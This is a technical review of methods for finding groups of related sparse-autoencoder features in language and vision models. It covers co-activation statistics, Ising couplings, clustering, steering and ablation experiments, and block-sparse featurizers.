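Suppose a million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length, and two unrelated features each fire 100 times, with all of a feature's firings in one document. The chance that both features fire in the same document is one in 1,000. If they do, they will fire on the same token about ten times, and five would be enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold. The actual false-positive rate is therefore about ten million times the intended one.

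Bursts also make it harder to show that two features exclude each other. Suppose two features each fire on 0.1% of tokens, but only in 1% of documents, 100 times in each. If they were independent, they would share only 2.3 documents on average in 23 million tokens, so the chance that they share none is about 10%, even though their token frequencies alone predict 23 coincidences. The analyst needs 230 million tokens to expect 23 shared documents.

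A method can still find the right couplings when samples are dependent. *A Unified Approach to Learning Ising Models* (2023) proves that nodewise logistic regression does so with a near-optimal number of samples when they come from a wide class of processes that change the variables through local updates. Text doesn't follow such a process, so this proof doesn't cover it. Even if the estimates converge, error bars that assume independent tokens will be too narrow.

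A better way to measure uncertainty is to resample whole documents:

1. Draw documents at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample.
2. Keep every token of each document drawn, and count a document twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Repeat the entire analysis, including the screening and the choice of penalty.
4. Do this a few hundred times and record how often each link appears.

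When documents are resampled with replacement, a given document is missing from about 37% of the resamples. A link that depends on one document will therefore disappear in 37% of them, and a link that any of three documents could support will disappear in about 5%. Resampling single tokens would hide a link's dependence on one document, because a link that rests on five coincidences in that document would lose all five in fewer than 1% of the resamples. The analyst should remove copies of the same page before resampling or count them as one document.

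Resampling can't establish that two features exclude each other, because a pair that never coincides in the data will never coincide in a resample. An upper limit on the rate of coincidence is more informative. If 23 coincidences are expected by chance and none are observed, the true rate is below about 13% of the chance rate, with 95% confidence. For rare features, this means a coupling below about −2. If the features fire in bursts within documents, the calculation should use the expected number of shared documents instead.

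Counting by sentence, as Winnicki and colleagues did, gives more coincidences than counting by token. If sentences are 25 tokens long, an average pair of features in the Llama dictionary would co-occur by chance in about 91 sentences per million tokens, compared with 3.8 tokens when counting by token. But counting by sentence, like counting by document, can hide the exclusion between "Monday" and "Tuesday".

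### What a shuffled control tests

The false-discovery estimates for the Gemma Scope graphs came from shuffled data, in which no feature depends on any other. They therefore estimate the share of links that would appear by chance, not the share that are indirect.

In the single-topic example, A and B coincide about seven times as often as they would after shuffling, even though the topic explains all of the link between them. If the topic feature were missing, or the method failed to account for it, the link would pass the shuffling control and look like a real discovery.

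Shuffling also makes the regressions easier than they are on real data. Correlations between real features can lead the lasso to choose a non-neighbour in place of a neighbour, but the control contains none of these errors because shuffled features are nearly uncorrelated. Shuffling the columns of a TopK code also breaks the rule that a fixed number of features are active, so any exclusion caused by that rule would be mistaken for a real finding.

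A test of direct dependence has to preserve everything except the link in question. To test the link between A and B, an analyst could predict A from all the features except B, then replace A's value on each token with a random draw at the predicted probability. Repeating this many times shows how often A and B would coincide without a direct link. In the topic example, they would coincide about 25,090 times, the same as the real count, so the test finds no evidence of a direct link. The test depends on an accurate prediction, and a linear regression would still give the wrong answer for the Spanish football features. It also needs a separate calculation for each link, which is practical for a few thousand candidates but not for 537 million pairs.

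### More text than neuroscientists or geneticists have

The salamander recording has only roughly 180,000 time windows, but the retinal cells fired often enough that two average cells would coincide about 104 times by chance. The Llama dictionary would need 27 million tokens to match that. The *E. coli* dataset is smaller still, at 805 samples, but nearly every sample measures nearly every gene, whereas a rare feature is off on nearly every token.

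Unlike neuroscientists and geneticists, SAE researchers can close this gap by collecting much more data, because running a model on more text is easy. With enough documents, sampling noise shrinks and chance coincidences stop mattering. The analyst can also lower the penalty, which reduces the distortion it causes. Choosing text where the features fire more often usually takes even less computation. If weather reports raised the firing rates of two temperature features from 0.01% to 1%, testing whether they exclude each other would take about 230,000 tokens instead of 2.3 billion. But the selection must not depend on which of the two features fires, because keeping only documents that contain at least one of them can make unrelated features appear to exclude each other.

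More text can't reveal a common cause that no feature records, correct a model that can't represent a joint effect, or undo absorption. Neuroscientists have a related problem with unrecorded cells. In *Maximum-entropy and representative samples of neuronal activity*, Porta Mana, Rostami and colleagues (2018) used the same measured averages to fit a maximum-entropy model in two ways. They fitted one to the recorded neurons alone, and another to the larger population, from which they derived the distribution for the recorded neurons. The two methods generally give different results, and a longer recording would make the averages more precise but wouldn't remove the difference. An analyst who fits a graph to part of a dictionary faces the same choice of method.

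The SAE also needs enough training text, because counting co-activations on billions of tokens can't make up for a dictionary trained on too few. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens, using the largest run as the reference. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a strict one-to-one match to the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction often came close to the reference with much less data, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the features have stabilized.

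In the GPT-2 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, features that did not recur across random seeds fired less often on average than those that did, and their explanations more often referred to surface details such as capital letters, punctuation or word fragments. An analyst could therefore use 2.3 billion tokens to establish that two rare features exclude each other, and then find that neither recurs when the SAE is retrained.

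## How well inferred groups match known concepts and act as units

Researchers can compare an inferred group with concepts they planted in artificial data or with concepts they already know a model represents. They can also change the group's activity and observe the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues made both kinds of comparison for groups inferred with an Ising model. Other teams have run intervention experiments, but none appears to have used groups of SAE features found by conditional co-activation.

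### Forty-eight known shapes

The synthetic benchmark has 48 shapes: six variants each of circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices and line segments. Each shape lies in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and rescaling gives them all the same average size so that none dominates the reconstruction error. Each data point is the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. Bhalla and colleagues trained nine TopK SAEs, each with 512 features, on two million of these points, varying the number of active features $k$ from 3 to 25.

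They first tested whether the SAEs captured each shape. For each one, they picked features one at a time, choosing the feature whose decoder direction explained the most remaining variance, and rebuilt the shape from those features alone. With about as many features as the shape has dimensions, the reconstruction was best in SAEs with $k$ near 4 and worse at lower or higher $k$. Even the best SAEs can't have captured the shapes fully, because four active features shared among four shapes leave one for each, and every type except the line segment spans at least two dimensions. The shapes also surround the origin, and feature activations can't be negative, so reaching every part of a shape takes at least one more feature than the shape has dimensions.

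The couplings gave the clearest groups at somewhat higher values of $k$, with about 8 to 16 active features, where the coupling matrix split into clean blocks that matched the true shapes. This range gives two to four active features for each shape present, and the shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average. With fewer active features, single features represented several shapes and the blocks were faint. With more, many features covered the same part of a shape, and its block broke into fragments. Reconstructions from the inferred groups reproduced the geometry of all eight shape types.

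This is good evidence that an Ising model can find groups under favourable conditions. It also makes one problem with TopK codes less worrying. Their fixed number of active features leaves the overall level of the couplings undetermined, but the penalty evidently set it at a level where the blocks stood out. But Bhalla and colleagues show the match only as a picture of the matrix, without a score, so we can't tell how many features ended up in the wrong block. The shapes also occur independently of one another, unlike most real concepts.

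### When concepts occur together

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* includes the harder test, with partial correlation in place of the Ising model. Its artificial data contain 128 concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes, with four in each of 300,000 samples. In one version the concepts occur independently, and in the other some tend to occur together. The paper trained an SAE on each version and grouped its features by their firing statistics in two ways, one using partial correlation and the other a method it calls ValuePCA. The score is the average share of a concept's variance that its best-matching group recovered:

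| Method | Independent concepts | Correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Features grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Features grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When concepts were correlated, ValuePCA's score fell by 0.19 and partial correlation's by only 0.06. This is the most direct evidence so far that holding other features fixed helps to separate concepts that merely occur together. However, the result comes from only one artificial dataset, and the paper doesn't report how strong the correlations were or include a test of an Ising model on the same data.

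Results on real models were weaker. Before turning to block-sparse featurizers, the same researchers used correlations and Ising-style couplings to look for curved concepts in SAEs for vision models, "without great success". They give no details, so the cause could be the method, the amount of data or the SAEs.

### Nine features from three concepts

For Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues assembled labelled text for nine concepts: colour, temperature, age, geography, days of the week, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. For six of them, the text came from templates, such as 150 sentences of the form "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different numbers. They used the labels to find the features that best reconstructed each concept. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions a concept spans, which is their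 main reason for saying that these SAEs dilute concepts. For example, some features fired on years with a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade.

To find which measure of similarity would group features of the same concept, they then took the three best features each for colour, days and temperature and compared all 36 pairs on five measures. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation probability separated the three concepts most clearly. Decoder similarity and the correlation of activation strengths failed to separate them. The paper doesn't single out the fifth measure, pointwise mutual information, as either a success or a failure.

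There are 280 ways to divide nine features into three groups of three, so a clean separation is unlikely to be luck. But the test provides little evidence about whether conditioning helps, because a simple conditional probability did about as well as the Ising model. The three concepts are largely unrelated, so there was not much confounding to remove. A better test would include concepts that often appear in the same text, such as temperature and rainfall. Using labels to choose the features also excluded the very common ones, which conditional probability handles worst.

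The success of conditional probability also suggests that features of the same concept often fired together. If they had excluded one another, their conditional probabilities would have been near zero, as they are for unrelated features. The comparison therefore probably left out shattered concepts, where negative couplings should help most.

The failure of ordinary correlation is hard to interpret because the correlation was computed from activation strengths, while the Ising model used on/off values. Features that always fire together can still have a much lower correlation in strength than in on/off values, so correlating the on/off values might have worked better. The five measures did not include partial correlation or the graphical lasso.

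### Turning couplings into clusters

The full method fits an Ising model to the binarised codes, clusters the absolute values of the couplings with the Louvain algorithm, and then checks whether each cluster is low-dimensional. The Louvain algorithm searches for clusters whose members are more strongly linked to one another than their total link strengths would predict. It tries to maximise the modularity

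$$Q = \frac{1}{2W}\sum_{a,b \text{ in same cluster}}\left(|J_{ab}| - \gamma\,\frac{w_a w_b}{2W}\right),$$

where $w_a$ is the sum of feature $a$'s absolute couplings, $2W$ is the sum of $w_a$ over all features, and $\gamma$ is a setting called the resolution. Every feature starts in its own cluster. The algorithm moves features one at a time to whichever neighbouring cluster raises $Q$ most. When no move helps, it treats each cluster as a single node and repeats the process.

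The resolution $\gamma$ determines how easily clusters merge. Joining two clusters raises $Q$ if the total coupling between them exceeds $\gamma$ times the product of their total weights, divided by $2W$. Suppose a graph has 1,000 families of seven features, and every pair within a family has a coupling of 2. Each family then has a total weight of 84, so at the usual setting of $\gamma = 1$, two families merge if the coupling between them exceeds 0.084. The false coupling of 0.14 in the Spanish football example would be enough. With $\gamma = 10$, the coupling must exceed 0.84. The threshold also falls as the number of families grows, so a setting that works on 512 features may merge too much in a full dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues don't state the resolution they used.

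Clustering on the absolute values of the couplings keeps families of mutually exclusive features, such as the weekdays, together, because negative couplings then count as links. It can also group unrelated concepts just because their features exclude each other. Clustering only on positive couplings would avoid this, but it would separate the weekday features unless a general weekday feature linked them. An analyst could run both versions to identify the groups that appear only with absolute values. Those groups depend on negative couplings, which take far more text to establish than positive ones.

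The Louvain algorithm also puts every feature in exactly one cluster. The La Liga feature belongs with both Spain and football, and a feature for the final digit of a year might also respond to other numbers. Such a feature will be missing from one of the clusters it fits, and its couplings to both may lead the algorithm to merge them. Bhalla and colleagues say that features with mixed roles muddle the co-activation signal. The Gemma Scope graph in *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* also had many small, incoherent clusters, along with a coherent one for the number 2 as a prefix.

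The final check is whether the variance of the principal components of a cluster's activations drops sharply after the first few. This suits captured concepts but can reject shattered ones. If seven weekday features fire at strength 1 on separate tokens, each on 0.1% of the text, all seven components have almost the same variance, so there is no drop. The check can also accept a group that reflects only a topic. If one unrecorded topic gives ten word features pairwise correlations of 0.39, their first component has more than seven times the variance of any other.

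### The groups found in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues ran this method on the Llama dictionary. Temperature, colours and political bias formed separate clusters with coherent geometry. The method also found a concept not on their list, the degree of uncertainty in scientific writing, which covers measurement error and imprecision. This is the most interesting result in the paper because finding unlisted concepts is the reason to use an unsupervised method, but it is a single example.

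These results show that the method can find recognisable concepts in a real model, but not how often it does. The paper names three of its nine labelled concepts as recovered and doesn't report whether the other six were. Days of the week are a notable omission because they were in the nine-feature comparison and their features may largely exclude one another. The paper also doesn't report how many clusters the method produced, how many failed the final check, or how randomly assembled groups would have looked.

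The paper also doesn't state how many features or tokens the fit on Llama used. So we can't tell whether omitted features acted as hidden common causes, or whether there was enough text to distinguish the negative couplings from noise.

Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping features after training the best tool available for now, but call it "a workaround, not a solution" because the groups can be only as good as the way the SAE divided the concept. Goodfire, where the work took place, says in its post that it doesn't expect this to be the most efficient method and is developing new architectures for the task.

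### Steering with groups from a few prompts

A group that matches a concept may still have no effect on the model's behaviour. The best evidence that co-activating features can act as a unit comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts that listed the capitals of three countries and then asked for a fourth. At every layer, they kept the five most active SAE features on each token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9, and removed features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. Each remaining connected set of features was a candidate module. For most prompts, two or three modules affected the output much more than the others.

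The team then used a new prompt format to test whether the modules could change the model's answers. To make the model answer about Nigeria when the question was about China, they set the China module's features to zero and amplified the Nigeria module. They did the same for relations, such as replacing "capital" with "language", and for both at once. The success rates varied widely between tasks:

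| What the intervention replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The results for country facts were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%. The modules were also fairly specific. Removing country modules left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verbs, and reduced it to 93% on translation. Removing verb modules reduced accuracy more, to between 63% and 73% on the three tasks. The modules for synonyms, antonyms and past tense almost never worked as targets. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model handles such broad relations elsewhere, perhaps in its attention heads.

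On country facts, steering with only the most influential feature for each concept or relation succeeded 83%, 83% and 75% of the time. Steering with whole modules raised the success rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. That supports steering with groups, but it doesn't show that co-activation chose the right members, because a module changes more features than the baseline does. A fairer comparison would use an equally large set of features chosen some other way.

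*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) controlled for group size when testing features selected for their role in a task rather than by co-activation. Removing nine of these features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples the model had answered correctly. Removing nine other features with similar firing frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 trials. Tests of groups inferred from co-activation should include the same kind of control.

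The modules that Deng and colleagues found also differ from the groups in an Ising or partial-correlation graph. The researchers used raw correlation, with nothing held fixed, over prompts of only about 30 tokens. Two features that fire only on the word "China" in such a prompt can easily correlate above 0.9, whatever their relationship in other text. Links join only neighbouring layers, so a module may consist largely of one concept's features at successive layers rather than several features that divide a concept within one layer. The extraction was automatic, but the researchers chose by hand which modules to use, and they combined several for translation and verbs. The experiments therefore show that groups of features can control an answer, but they don't test whether conditional statistics can be used to find such groups.

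### Removing groups of attention heads

In the closest test of conditional statistics, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) applied Bhalla and colleagues' approach to attention heads, which move information between tokens, instead of sparse-autoencoder features. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded how strongly each head focused on a single token, and counted the head as on if this value was above its own median. Xu then fitted an Ising model, clustered the heads by the absolute values of their couplings, removed one cluster and compared the damage with that from removing five random sets of the same size.

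In the standard models OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, removing the cluster did more harm than removing random heads in all four tests, though the effect was weak in one. On ordinary text, removing the cluster's ten heads from OLMo cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 27.8% to 10.4%, while removing random sets of heads never increased its prediction error. Removing the cluster's nine heads from Pythia cut accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% but hardly changed the average prediction error, so whether a group appears to matter can depend on the measure used.

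The result was different for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. On ordinary text, the clusters were unrelated to the known types of head. Xu then sorted the texts by which subnetworks they used and fitted a separate Ising model to each set. In one set, the clusters matched the known types better than in any of ten random divisions of the texts. But removing the chosen cluster of 22 heads reduced the model's prediction error, more than removing random heads did. A cluster can therefore pass this kind of statistical test without helping the model's predictions.

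Xu also found that mutual information, which doesn't hold other heads fixed, matched the known types about twice as well as Ising couplings did in the two standard models. The median cut-off makes every head active exactly half the time, so there are no very common units to correct for, which Xu suggests is one reason the Ising model had no advantage. This result may not carry over to SAE features, because their firing rates vary widely.

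The clusters also depended strongly on the text. For the same model, clusters from artificial sequences barely agreed with clusters from ordinary text, scoring at most 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu used the known head types to choose the number of clusters and which cluster to remove. The positive results therefore show that useful groups were among the candidates, not that the statistics alone were enough to identify them.

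### Learning the groups during training

Block-sparse featurizers avoid inferring groups from an existing dictionary. In *Structuring Sparsity*, the code consists of blocks $z_g$ with a few entries each, and each block has its own set of decoder directions $D_g$. The main designs keep the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and set the rest to zero:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \,\in\, \text{top } k} z_g D_g$$

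Unlike SAE activations, the entries within a block can be negative, so two directions are enough to represent a circle around the origin. The norm of $z_g$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and the individual entries give its position on the curve or surface.

Blocks also give a shorter description of which directions are active. By our calculation, it takes about 664 bits to specify which 64 of 32,768 separate features are active. If the same directions form 8,192 blocks of four, specifying 16 active blocks takes about 164 bits. The paper measured the total description length for the vision model DINOv3, including the bits needed for the activation values and the remaining error. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than an SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, and blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest. When blocks could use up to 16 dimensions, they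 used only about three on average.

On artificial mixtures of known shapes, the three designs in the paper recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53%. This comparison overstates their advantage over grouping features after training, because the SAE's features had not been grouped. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, grouping by partial correlation closed about 70% of the gap when concepts were independent and 56% when they were correlated.

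The examples from real vision models are persuasive. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that detect curves, each responding to a limited range of orientations. SAE features divide the orientations even more finely, but one block stayed active for all of them. In DINOv3, one block tracked the amount of light falling on an object as a simulated sun moved around it, and another tracked the shadows, for all 12 objects tested. In the image generator SDXL, moving within a block changed the generated image, for instance producing different kinds of hat, though the paper shows this only through example images.

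Learned blocks still split some concepts. *A Deeper Analysis* found that a split concept nearly always occupied exactly two blocks, whose directions were almost perpendicular. Splits persisted even with only as many blocks as concepts. A new selection rule, which makes overlapping blocks compete during training, raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, most concepts covered several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect. Chang and Krutsylo describe this as a gap between what the groups can represent and what they learn. In the artificial data, the two halves of a split concept fired together more often than chance predicts, so co-activation statistics might help reunite them.

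So far, the evidence for block-sparse featurizers comes from vision. *Structuring Sparsity* suggests that they would probably fit language poorly if applied directly, just as ordinary SAEs fit curved concepts poorly. The block size is also fixed in advance, while concepts vary in dimension. *A Deeper Analysis* found that some three-direction blocks merged up to three unrelated one-dimensional concepts, and its attempts to train blocks of mixed sizes failed. For language models, neither approach has yet passed the decisive test, which is to infer groups without labels, remove each one, and compare the effect with that of removing equally active features chosen at random.
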